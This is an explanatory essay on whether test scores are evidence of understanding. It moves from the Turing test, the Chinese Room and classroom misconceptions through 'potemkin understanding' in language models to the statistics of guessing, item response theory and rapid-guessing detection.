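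Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, uses this difference to defend Turing's test. Suppose a candidate can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. By his formula, the chance that it replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of 1,000 conversations chosen at random is below 1 in 10²⁷. A candidate that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle a large share of all conversations, including those the judge never tried.

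A machine that relied on memory would have to store a reply for each possible conversation. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of possible conversations. Shieber generously assumes that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table covering all conversations of 670 characters, which is less than a minute of talk, would exceed that capacity.

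This defence depends on the judge's freedom to ask anything. A lookup table for an exam with 40 fixed questions needs only 40 rows, and a stolen answer key is such a table. Ruling out pure lookup also doesn't rule out other ways to pass without understanding. Block himself suggested combining a modest store of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

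In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) doubts that a lookup table that passed the test would be unintelligent. If scientists write a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could work out all its replies in advance and store them in a table. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. This argument has some force for a table that covers every possible conversation, but nobody credits a person who steals an answer key with the understanding that went into writing it.

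### The Chinese Room and other minds

Block allowed that a machine with general methods of learning and problem-solving could be intelligent. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, thought that no program could be enough. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle imagines himself alone in a room, following a program for responding to Chinese characters that people slip under the door. He sends back suitable characters, and the people outside suppose that somebody in the room speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand the language. A computer running the program would do nothing more than he does, so he concludes that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking".

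The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six replies to Searle's argument. According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word. Defenders can say that his head would then contain a second system, which understands Chinese although he does not. People's intuitions about this differ, and neither side has an experiment that would settle it.

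The argument is also of little use for choosing between tests. If it succeeds, it counts equally against a program that can solve every new mechanics problem and one that has memorised a single exam paper. A school that wants to know whether a student or a computer tutor can solve an unfamiliar ladder problem still needs a way to distinguish that ability from memorisation.

Turing had already answered a similar objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He pointed out that people can't observe each other's thoughts and usually adopt the polite convention that everyone thinks. He compared his test to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his imagined example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would work as well as or better than "a summer's day" in the first line of the candidate's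 sonnet, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan.

Answers to questions like this are much better evidence than a recited sonnet. But the comparison with other people is incomplete, because an examiner knows more about a person than their answers. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, argues that people attribute thought to others first because they look human and only then because their replies are coherent. This is reasonable, since other people have similar brains and learn in similar ways. When a person answers well, the examiner already has good reason to rule out some explanations, such as an enormous lookup table.

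### Pupils who pass without understanding

People can also pass a test without understanding the material. In the early 1970s Stanley Erlwanger interviewed a twelve-year-old American boy called Benny, who was making good progress in a mathematics programme called Individually Prescribed Instruction. Pupils worked through booklets at their own pace and needed about 80% on a test to move on. Benny's teacher considered him one of her better pupils.

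In *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, Erlwanger (1973) found that Benny had invented many of his own rules. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2 and 5/10 became 1.5. The rule gives 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, and he saw nothing wrong with that. He also used the multiplication rule for placing the decimal point when he added, counting the decimal places in both numbers. He therefore got 0.7 × 0.5 right, as 0.35, but gave 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4.

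The marking helped hide the problem. An aide checked each answer against a key and could mark an equivalent answer wrong if it was in a different form. Benny concluded that a problem could have several correct answers and that his job was to find the one in the key. He could change his answers until enough of them matched. Erlwanger studied only one child, so we can't tell how common such cases are. His study does show that a pupil can repeatedly pass a mastery test while holding mistaken beliefs about decimals that one conversation would reveal.

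Physics teachers later found a similar problem in much larger groups. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the *Force Concept Inventory*, a multiple-choice test that requires almost no calculation. In one item, students compare the forces that a heavy truck and a small car exert on each other when they collide. The forces are equal, but many students choose the option in which the truck exerts the greater force. Wrong options like this one come from common student mistakes, so each item offers a choice between Newton's theory and a plausible rival.

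Richard Hake (1998) measured how much students improved on this test and its forerunner with a figure called the normalised gain:

gain = (final score − initial score) / (100 − initial score)

Hake's normalized gain is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved. A class that rises from 40% to 54% has a gain of 14/60, or about 0.23. The 14 traditionally taught courses in Hake's survey, which had 2,084 students, also averaged 0.23. The 48 courses with more discussion and hands-on work averaged 0.48. The schools and colleges chose their own teaching methods, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. But students in the traditional courses were passing ordinary physics examinations despite their low gains.

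Eric Mazur, who taught physics at Harvard, gave his students the forerunner of the Force Concept Inventory. One student asked whether to answer as he had taught them or as she really thought about these things. In *Peer Instruction* (1997), Mazur describes following up with pairs of exam questions on the same topic. One question asked for the currents and voltages in a circuit with two batteries and several resistors. The other showed three identical bulbs in a row, with a switch that let the current bypass the third, and asked what would happen to the bulbs' brightness when the switch closed.

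The second question is much easier for anyone who understands how the parts of the circuit depend on one another. The third bulb goes out and the resistance falls by a third, so the current through the other two rises by half. Yet students averaged 4.9 out of 10 on it, against 6.9 on the calculation, and some got full marks for the calculation and none for the question about the bulbs. They had learned a reliable procedure for solving circuit problems without picturing what happens in the circuit.

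### Potemkin understanding

Mazur's students and Benny made mistakes that a good examiner can learn to expect. The *Force Concept Inventory* depends on this, since its wrong options are useful only if they match what people tend to believe. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that all tests of human understanding depend on it too, because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the endless ways possible in theory.

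Suppose, for simplicity, that children compare decimals in only three ways. Some do it correctly, some think the longer decimal is larger, and some think the shorter one is.

| Child's rule | Larger of 0.3 and 0.125 | Larger of 0.4 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Longer is larger | 0.125 (wrong) | 0.45 |
| Shorter is larger | 0.3 | 0.4 (wrong) |

Only a child with the correct rule gets both items right, so two items are enough. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a *keystone*. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. Let *f*₀ be the correct interpretation, and let *H* be the set of all interpretations that people actually have. A keystone *S* is a smallest set of questions for which

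if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*₀

Now suppose a test-taker gets both decimal items right but thinks 9.11 is larger than 9.9. None of the three rules produces that combination, so anyone relying on the two items would wrongly conclude that this test-taker understands decimals. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They point out that a keystone for people also works for language models if models have the same possible interpretations as people, though it would be enough for every interpretation a model can have to be one a person can have too.

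*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes two language models that could explain perfectly how to compare decimals digit by digit but did not do it reliably. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, correctly compared 9.90 and 9.11 when it used them as a teaching example. The mistake is familiar from classrooms, since it fits the "longer is larger" rule, but it seems strange beside a perfect explanation.

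To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts that they had defined correctly:

- **Classifying examples.** The reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means chance. Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no items wrong, so the models got about 28% wrong.
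- **Producing an example.** The models failed 40% of the time, from 23% for Claude 3.5 to 62% for Qwen2-VL.
- **Editing an example** so that it did or did not fit the concept. The models failed 40% of the time here too.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. It then recognised that the word did not rhyme. The researchers also asked models to produce an example and later to judge it. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can't infer from these rates how often the latest models fail.

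A correct definition may be too weak a test of understanding, since a student could have memorised it. When the researchers also required correct classifications, success on ten further items rose only modestly. But they gave none of the tasks to people. Their only answer to the concern that people might fail too is to show examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. A critic, in *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, but doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The critic also halves all three failure rates to undo the scaling, but the researchers had scaled only the classification rate.

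Some of the labels, unlike those in the rhyme example, also leave room for disagreement. Behavioural scientists judged whether 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting showed particular psychological biases. A model whose answers differ from theirs may still understand the biases.

### People are inconsistent too

People can also define a concept correctly and then misclassify an example, so the claim that no person could give such a combination of answers is too strong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites earlier work in which people who could state the difference between odd and even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number.

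In one experiment, 142 people and 46 language models read short scenarios and chose between two endings. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, nearly everyone knows that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, the intended answer is that it gets colder, but people and models both often chose "warmer". People averaged 71% overall, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 92% of the time when an action had its usual result, and 79% when a small change prevented that result.

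Guessing cannot explain all of this. When a second group of 70 people saw some of the items again, they tended to repeat their mistakes, and some defended their answers. But repeating a mistake does not prove that they were reasoning badly. Someone who reads the soup scenario as a story in which the stove must matter will answer "warmer" each time and give a sensible reason. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the items are somewhat ambiguous.

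People and models found many of the same items hard, but the match was imperfect. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, both well above the human average, but their answers were less like people's than those of some weaker models. *CogGym* (2026) repeated 15 published psychology experiments with new participants. On average, the new participants' mean answers shared 84% of their variance with the original participants', while Gemini 3.1 Pro's shared 62%. A test designed around human mistakes can therefore miss some of a model's mistakes.

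### Tests with an invented language

Unusual mistakes do not show that a model has no grasp of meaning. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the view that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They gave models the rules of invented languages but no examples of correct output. The rules required text so unlike ordinary writing that following familiar patterns would usually lead to a wrong answer.

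One set of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. The researchers asked for an ordinary story, an ordinary story after showing the model a list of the rare pairs, and a story in a language made from those pairs. The median share of rare pairs in GPT-4o's stories was 0%, 0.2% and 57%, respectively. If the model had merely copied from its prompt, the second and third figures should have been similar, because both prompts contained the list.

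In a harder task, the models had to translate between two invented languages. In the first, the ending *-qw* marks the past, *-jx* the present and *-kz* the future. In the second, *-jx* marks the past, *-kz* the present and *-qw* the future, so copying an ending changes the tense. The models had to follow about 15 such rules at once, and their output was closer to the answer key than random strings were. In another version, the answers consisted mainly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median similarity was 0.65 for Qwen with step-by-step "thinking" switched on, 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for two other models.

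Qwen sometimes matched the key exactly. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, since searches of large collections of training text found no sign of these tasks. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions based on meaning, but they do not claim that the models reason or understand as people do. A few clear successes are enough to support their conclusion, because they are arguing against the view that such success is impossible.

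Models like those Zimmerman and colleagues tested do well on standard benchmarks. GPT-4, for example, had scored 86.4% on MMLU, a large collection of questions on academic subjects. The researchers think the most plausible reason for the gap between such scores and their own results is that at least some benchmarks lack construct validity. Their experiment supports this conclusion less well than their first, because many people who would do well on academic questions might also fail to apply 15 or 17 unfamiliar rules at once, and no people took the invented-language tests.

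### Comparing people and machines fairly

Chaz Firestone proposed ways to deal with this problem in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Psychologists do not conclude that infants lack an ability just because they fail a test that requires speech, and he asks researchers to take similar care with machines. His examples come mostly from vision. An image-recognition program may mislabel a photograph after someone changes its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. People may avoid this mistake partly because their eyes are too coarse to register the change, so the error may not simply be a failure to see as people do.

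Firestone recommends giving machines some human limits, for instance by blurring the images as an eye would. Researchers can also give people some of the machine's limits. A program shown coloured static has to choose a label from a fixed list, whereas a person would just call it static. When Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a program had given such images, most did much better than chance. Firestone suggests giving people and machines separate versions of a task, suited to each, when the same task would put different demands on them.

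Giving people and machines the same test can make a machine look less or more capable than it is. The same medical exam questions test different things in a student who answers from memory and a model trained on thousands of medical textbooks. The model's training may explain a score that would be good evidence of clinical judgment in the student.

For the potemkin tasks, a fair comparison would ask people who can define each concept to classify, produce and edit the same examples without looking anything up. If they failed 5% of the time where models failed 40%, a correct definition would be much weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. For the invented languages, people would need the same written rules and enough time to apply them. Models would need a version that does not depend on spelling, because they process text in chunks that are often whole words, and strings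 such as *-qw* break up the chunks they have learned.

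## How much of a score chance can produce

Taking a high score as evidence of understanding assumes that people who do not understand the subject would not score as well. The simplest way this assumption can fail is through luck. How much luck can raise a score depends mainly on the number of options per item, the number of items and the number of attempts.

### Knowing or guessing

In the simplest model of a multiple-choice test, a student either knows the answer to an item or picks one of its *k* options at random. If the student knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses the rest, then on average

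accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*) / *k*

A student who knows nothing has an expected accuracy of 1/*k*, which is the guessing floor. Solving the equation for *p* gives the *chance-adjusted score*:

*p* = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A student who gets 62.5% of four-option items right has an adjusted score of (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. According to the model, the student knew half of the answers and guessed the rest, getting a quarter of those guesses right. The same 62.5% would give an adjusted score of 0.53 with five options and 0.25 on true-or-false items.

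If the student left some items blank, only the wrong answers indicate how much the student guessed. A blind guesser on four-option items gets, on average, one right for every three wrong, so the estimated number of known answers is the number right minus a third of the number wrong. For a student with 25 right out of 40, the estimate is 20 if the other 15 are wrong, and 22 if 9 are wrong and 6 are blank.

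Adjusting for chance matters most for low scores. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 305 four-option questions. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. The adjustment lowers the weakest model's score by about 14 points, to 43.6%, but the strongest model's by only about three, to 87.3%. The models did much worse on other questions that required written answers, and none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but blind guessing can explain very little of the gap for the strongest model.

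### The spread of lucky scores

These formulas describe averages, and some guessers do much better than average. On 100 four-option items, blind guessers average 25 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. Foley (2016) calculates in *Getting Lucky* that about 15% of them get 30 or more. To keep their chance of passing below 5%, an examiner has to set the pass mark at 33 or higher. The 5% limit is a convention, and Foley suggests 1% when the stakes are very high.

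Shorter tests need a higher pass mark as a percentage, because luck has less chance to even out. The figures for 40 and 100 items are Foley's, and the same calculation gives the one for 10:

| Four-option items | Average by blind guessing | Lowest pass mark that keeps guessers below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 6 (60%) |
| 40 | 10 | 16 (40%) |
| 100 | 25 | 33 (33%) |

Retakes also help guessers. If a guesser has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, the chance of passing at least once in four attempts is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. To bring that four-attempt chance below 5% on the 100-item test, the examiner would have to raise the pass mark from 33 to 36.

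Foley found that some real examinations gave guessers a good chance of avoiding the bottom category. One was a national test that sorted adults into seven levels. A short preliminary test decided which of three versions each person took, and each version had 38 items with three options. Somebody who guessed on every item of both tests had a 79% chance of reaching at least Level 2, a 55% chance of reaching Level 3, and only a 4% chance of reaching Level 4 or higher. Results at Level 4 and above were therefore still evidence of knowledge, but a Level 3 result was poor evidence that a person knew more than somebody at Level 1.

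One remedy is to add easy items on the same subject. A borderline candidate will get nearly all of them right, while a guesser will get only a third or a quarter, so the examiner can raise the pass mark without making it harder for borderline candidates to pass. But the test takes longer, and the extra items do little to distinguish between candidates near the pass mark.

Foley points out that a student who cannot read the language of a test may have to guess on every item. He also imagines a teacher who tells very weak students to guess blindly instead of trying the items. This would be unethical, but it could raise their scores, because item writers try to make the wrong options attractive to people who lack the knowledge.

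### Partial knowledge and misinformation

If wrong options attract some students, those students are not choosing at random. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know the answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". An example from Han (2012), in *Fixing the c Parameter in the Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, shows two ways in which it fails. Two items ask how many prime numbers there are below 20, and the correct answer is 8. They differ only in their options:

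| Test-taker | Options 7, 8, 9, 18, none of these | Options 0, 1, 8, 20, 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what a prime is | 8 | 8 |
| Thinks that 1 is also a prime | 9 (wrong) | 8 |
| Has never heard of primes | Right one time in five | Right one time in five |

A student who counts 1 as a prime gets nine. On the version that offers 9, the student will choose that wrong answer and would have had a better chance by guessing with no knowledge at all. On the other version, the four wrong options are clearly absurd, so the student chooses 8. The same incomplete knowledge gets no marks on one version and full marks on the other.

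Partial knowledge also shows up when students get a second try. In *Multiple-Choice Testing Using Immediate Feedback—Assessment Technique (IF AT®) Forms*, Merrel, Cirillo and colleagues (2015) studied answer sheets on which students scratch off a film to see whether their choice is correct. After a wrong first choice on a five-option item, a blind guess among the remaining four would be right 25% of the time, but over 8,775 questions the students' second answers were right 44.9% of the time. Merrel and colleagues conclude that students learned from the mistake, perhaps by rereading the problem.

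The students may also have had partial knowledge from the start. If some had narrowed the options to two before their first choice, they would always get the second answer right after a wrong first one. If the others were guessing blindly, the first group would need to account for only (0.449 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 27%, of the wrong first choices to produce the overall rate of 44.9%. The result is therefore consistent with either learning or partial knowledge, but blind guessing alone cannot explain it.

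A chance-adjusted score is a poor estimate of how many answers somebody knew. A student who knows half the answers on a four-option test and can rule out two wrong options on each of the rest will average 75%. The adjusted score is 67%, although the student knows only 50% of the answers. Misinformation has the opposite effect and can push a score below the level expected from random guessing.

Language models also tend to choose the same wrong options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. It finds that their errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. This is probably because the models learned some of the same false information, or because the same wording leads them to a wrong option.

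### The three-parameter model

*Item response theory* describes how the probability of a right answer to an item rises with a test-taker's ability. Its most common model for multiple-choice items is the three-parameter logistic model:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) *F*, where *F* = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*(*θ* − *b*)])

Here *P* is the probability that a person of ability *θ* (the Greek letter theta) answers correctly. Testers usually set the scale so that average ability is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The other three quantities belong to the item:

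- **Difficulty, *b*,** is the ability at which *F* equals one half.
- **Discrimination, *a*,** sets how steeply *F* rises around that point.
- **The lower asymptote, *c*,** is the value that *P* approaches as ability becomes very low.

In *The Three-Parameter Model*, De Ayala (2022) builds the model from two routes to a right answer. A person succeeds through ability with probability *F*. In the remaining 1 − *F* of cases, the person can still succeed by chance, with probability *c*. The total probability of a right answer is therefore *F* + *c*(1 − *F*), or equivalently *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*.

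For an item with *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25, the probabilities are:

| Ability *θ* | *F* | *P* |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

At *θ* = 0, where ability matches the item's difficulty, the probability is 62.5%, as in the earlier example. Unlike in the simple model, the chance of knowing an answer now depends on the person's ability and on the item.

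The parameter *c*, often called the guessing parameter, need not equal the 1/*k* expected from blind guessing. De Ayala says it is typically lower, because some distractors attract weak test-takers more than the right answer does. Han's data from real examinations only partly support this. The average *c* was 0.251 on a geometry examination and 0.260 on an English one, both with four options, and 0.198 on an admissions test with five. Individual items varied much more. Two of the 31 geometry items had values of about 0.09, so weak students did far worse on them than blind guessers would. Some other geometry items must have had values above 0.25, since the average was 0.251.

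Estimates of *c* can also be wrong because few test-takers are weak enough to reveal the floor. De Ayala compares two items, one with *c* = 0.435, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.05, and the other with *c* = 0, *a* = 0.56 and *b* = −1.8. Their curves differ by less than 0.018 at abilities between −1 and 3. If all the candidates fell in that range, an examiner could hardly tell the two items apart, even though one has a very high floor and the other has none.

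Han therefore recommends setting *c* to 1/*k* instead of estimating it. Guessing then means only blind guessing, and ruling out absurd options counts as part of solving the item, so absurd options simply make an item easier. With *c* fixed, the model fitted most of the geometry and English items about as well as before, but fitted the few with very low floors badly. Neither version accounts for some people guessing more boldly or cleverly than others of the same ability.

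### What a floor costs

If nobody could guess the answer to an item, a right answer would be good evidence of ability. When a quarter of the people who don't know the answer get it right anyway, the evidence is weaker. Statisticians measure how much an item reveals about ability by its *Fisher information*:

information = (*P*′)² / [*P*(1 − *P*)]

*P*′ is the slope of the curve at a given ability, so the numerator is large when a small change in ability changes the chance of success a lot. The denominator is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. A test's total information is the sum of the information from its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of that total.

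Peh and colleagues work out the cost of a floor for tests on which candidates may use an AI, where the floor is the AI's own success rate, but the algebra is the same for guessing. A floor multiplies the slope by 1 − *c*, and it also multiplies the chance of a wrong answer by 1 − *c*. Putting both into the formula gives

information with floor = (1 − *c*/*P*) × information without floor

For a person whose ability matches the item's difficulty, *P* is (1 + *c*)/2, so the share of information that survives is (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*). The test needs (1 + *c*)/(1 − *c*) times as many items to measure that person equally well. If *c* is 1/*k*, the numbers of items needed to match 40 items without a floor are:

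| Options per item | Information kept | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 120 |
| 3 | 50% | 80 |
| 4 | 60% | 67 |
| 5 | 67% | 60 |

An extra option helps only if somebody might choose it, even though the table seems to support adding more. Foley notes that four-option items with an implausible distractor may work much like three-option ones, and that specialists increasingly support using three options.

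Guessing removes more information about weaker people. Somebody two units below the difficulty of the item in the earlier table has a 29% chance of answering correctly, nearly all of it from guessing. Only about an eighth of the information about that person remains, so the test would need about eight times as many such items to match the precision of a test without guessing. For somebody two units above the item's difficulty, three-quarters remains. A multiple-choice benchmark that is far too hard for every model is therefore a poor way to compare them, because most of their right answers are luck.

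### How many right answers show a skill

A teacher often wants to know whether a student has learned a particular skill, such as dividing both sides of an equation by the same number. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes teaching programs that track this. About 150 American schools were using them for mathematics. The programs treat each skill as either learned or not. The *guess rate*, *g*, is the probability that a student who has not learned the skill still gets a step right, and the *slip rate*, *s*, is the probability that a student who has learned it gets the step wrong.

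The program starts with an estimate *L* of the probability that the student has the skill, and updates it after each answer using Bayes' rule. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, gives the update after a right answer as

new *L* = *L*(1 − *s*) / [*L*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *L*)*g*]

The full model then raises the estimate a little, because students may learn from practice. That step can be left out for a test without teaching.

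If a student has an even chance of having the skill, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.25, one right answer raises the probability that they have the skill to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.125), or 0.78. A second raises it to 0.93 and a third to 0.98. Corbett and colleagues' programs move a student on when the probability reaches 0.95, so three right answers would be enough. On true-or-false items, with a guess rate of 0.5, the student would need six.

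The result also depends on the starting estimate. If only one student in ten had the skill beforehand, three right answers on four-option items would raise the probability to 0.84. A wrong answer lowers the probability considerably. In the example that began with an even chance, a mistake after three right answers would reduce it from 0.98 to 0.86.

The guess and slip rates must also add up to less than 1. Otherwise a student without the skill would be at least as likely to answer correctly as a student with it, and the program would lower its estimate or leave it unchanged after a correct answer.

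These figures depend on a student's answers being independent of one another, given whether the student has the skill. A guesser who gets the first item right must be no more likely than any other guesser to get the next one right. Blind guesses meet this condition, but answers based on mistaken rules do not. In a hypothetical class, half the students can compare decimals. Of the rest, a quarter follow the rule "longer is larger" and the others follow "shorter is larger". The test has three items, and the longer decimal is larger in all of them.

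The guess rate on each item is still 0.25, but the same children, those with the "longer is larger" rule, succeed every time. With the same slip rate as before, the probability that a child has the skill after three right answers is only 0.74. That is slightly lower than after one right answer, because children with the correct rule occasionally slip and children with the "longer is larger" rule never do. Including a pair in which the shorter decimal is larger would help more than adding ten items of the same kind. Items about a single passage or case can also depend on one another, and psychometricians often treat items that share a passage or case as one large item.

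### Several tries at the same item

Researchers sometimes let a language model answer an item several times and count the item as solved if any answer is right. On multiple-choice items this raises the guessing floor quickly. With *n* independent guesses among *k* options, the chance of at least one success is

floor = 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ

If any correct try counts, random guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average with one try, 68% with four and 94% with ten. A score of 70% with four tries is therefore only about 5% after adjusting for chance. This calculation assumes that the guesses vary. A model that repeats the same wrong answer gains nothing from more tries.

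Pooling the answers of different models creates the same problem. If 15 models guessed blindly on a set of four-option questions, at least one of them would be right on about 98.7% of the questions. So when at least one of 15 models is right on 98% of the questions, that doesn't show that the models together know nearly everything on the test. Models that make the same mistakes could score lower than the guessers even if each of them knew far more.

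Counting a question as solved if any attempt is right is easier to defend when lucky answers are rare. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guesser has a 0.1% chance of being right on one try and less than a 10% chance of being right at least once in 100 tries. This scoring also makes sense when users can identify the right attempt without the answer key, for example by having a computer check a mathematical proof. Someone who gets four different answers to a legal question has no comparable way to tell which is right.

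If a model answers each four-option question several times, random guessing still scores 25% on average, whether the scoring averages all the tries or counts only the most common answer, with ties broken at random. Requiring four right answers out of four lowers the score from guessing to 0.4%. But a model that knows the answer and slips independently on one try in ten would then pass only 66% of the time.

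## Detecting guesses from the speed and pattern of answers

The formulas for chance estimate how many right answers on a test were lucky, but they can't identify which ones. Computer-based tests give examiners more evidence because they record how long each answer took.

### Answers given too fast

*Rapid guessing* means answering an item in less time than it takes to read and consider it. People do it in timed exams when they are running out of time. In tests that have no consequences for them, they do it on and off throughout, often because they have stopped trying.

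Wise and Kuhfeld, in *What Happens When Test Takers Disengage?*, use data from MAP Growth, a test for American schoolchildren, to give three reasons for treating very fast answers as guesses. Answers that came too quickly for the child to have understood the item were much less accurate than slower ones. Among the slower answers, children who did better on the whole test were right more often, but among the fast ones this relation mostly disappeared. The children who answered fast also preferred options in the middle of the list, so they were right about a third of the time when the correct answer was B, but only about a seventh of the time when it was D.

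Rapid guessers can do noticeably better or worse than 25% on a single four-option item. If each letter is correct equally often, these differences cancel out over the test, and their average accuracy is 25%.

### Setting a time limit

An examiner needs a time threshold to separate guesses from real attempts. The simplest choice is the same threshold for every item. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which describes a test of concepts, uses five seconds. But some items take longer to read than others, so other examiners use a percentage of each item's average time. At 10%, an item that takes a minute on average has a threshold of six seconds.

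An examiner can also set the threshold by plotting everyone's response times for an item. If the plot has one hump of very fast answers and another of slower ones, the threshold goes in the dip between them. Another method sets the threshold at the longest time for which people who answered that fast or faster did no better than chance.

These methods can disagree badly. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification*, compared several of them on 98 mathematics items from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. One established method could set thresholds for only 64 of the items, and another for only 68. On one item with a median time of 39 seconds, different methods put the threshold at 5, 6, 45 and 132 seconds. The last two are useless because they would classify more than half of the students as guessers.

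Even the best threshold misclassifies some answers, because some guessers are slow and some students who know the answer are quick. In *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026) simulated tests in which 10% of answers were rapid guesses. When the guessers glanced at the item first, the best possible threshold misclassified 6% of all answers. Nearly all of these were guesses classified as real attempts, so more than half of the guesses went undetected. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, since about a quarter of its "rapid" guesses took longer than a typical real attempt. But the paper also cites an experiment with real participants in which 8.0% to 16.4% of classifications were wrong.

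Once each item has a threshold, an examiner can calculate a person's *response time effort*:

response time effort = items answered at a plausible speed / all items

A student who rushes 6 of 40 items has a response time effort of 34/40, or 0.85. Many researchers treat anyone below 0.9 as disengaged. The quantum computing test uses a cut-off of 0.8, partly because students could leave the page during the test, which made their times less reliable.

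In *The Impact of Time of Day on Engagement and Performance*, Henriques, Leventhal and colleagues applied the 0.9 cut-off to 1,397 university students who took a 50-item ethical reasoning test at home. The cut-off excluded 11.6% of those who started in the morning or afternoon and about 14% of those who started later, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the morning students, the average score rose from 30.1 to 32.3 after the exclusions. If about 11.6% of them were excluded, the excluded students must have averaged about 13. With eight options per item, blind guessing on the whole test would give about 6, so they had probably tried on some of the items.

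### Why rapid guessing usually lowers a score

Rapid guessing earns more than leaving items blank, but usually less than trying to work out the answers. Suppose a student would get 70% of four-option items right by trying. If the student rushes 10 of the 40 items, the expected score falls from 70% to 59% (30 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.25 = 23.5 items). Rapid guessing raises a score only when trying would do worse than chance, as can happen when a misconception, such as thinking that 1 is a prime number, leads the student to a wrong option.

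Wise (2017), in *Rapid-guessing behavior*, describes a rapid guess as a choice to briefly opt out of being measured. Rapid guessing is a good reason to distrust a low score, but it rarely explains a high one. A long run of answers that are both very fast and correct suggests instead that the candidate had seen the questions before.

Rapid guessing can distort comparisons between groups. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026) cites a study by Anaya and Zamarro, who found that boys guessed rapidly more often than girls of the same ability in PISA. Allowing for this shifted the gender gap in boys' favour by up to 36% of a standard deviation in mathematics and 40% in science.

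Welling and colleagues report that estimates of rapid guessing in large assessments range from under 1% to nearly 20% of answers. The estimates vary partly because studies use different time thresholds and partly because the tests differ. *Rapid guessing rates across administration mode and test setting* (Kroehne, Deribo and Goldhammer, 2020) found higher rates among German university students who took a test online without supervision. *Item characteristics and test-taker disengagement in PISA* found that rapid guessing in the 2018 PISA reading test occurred mainly on simple multiple-choice questions.

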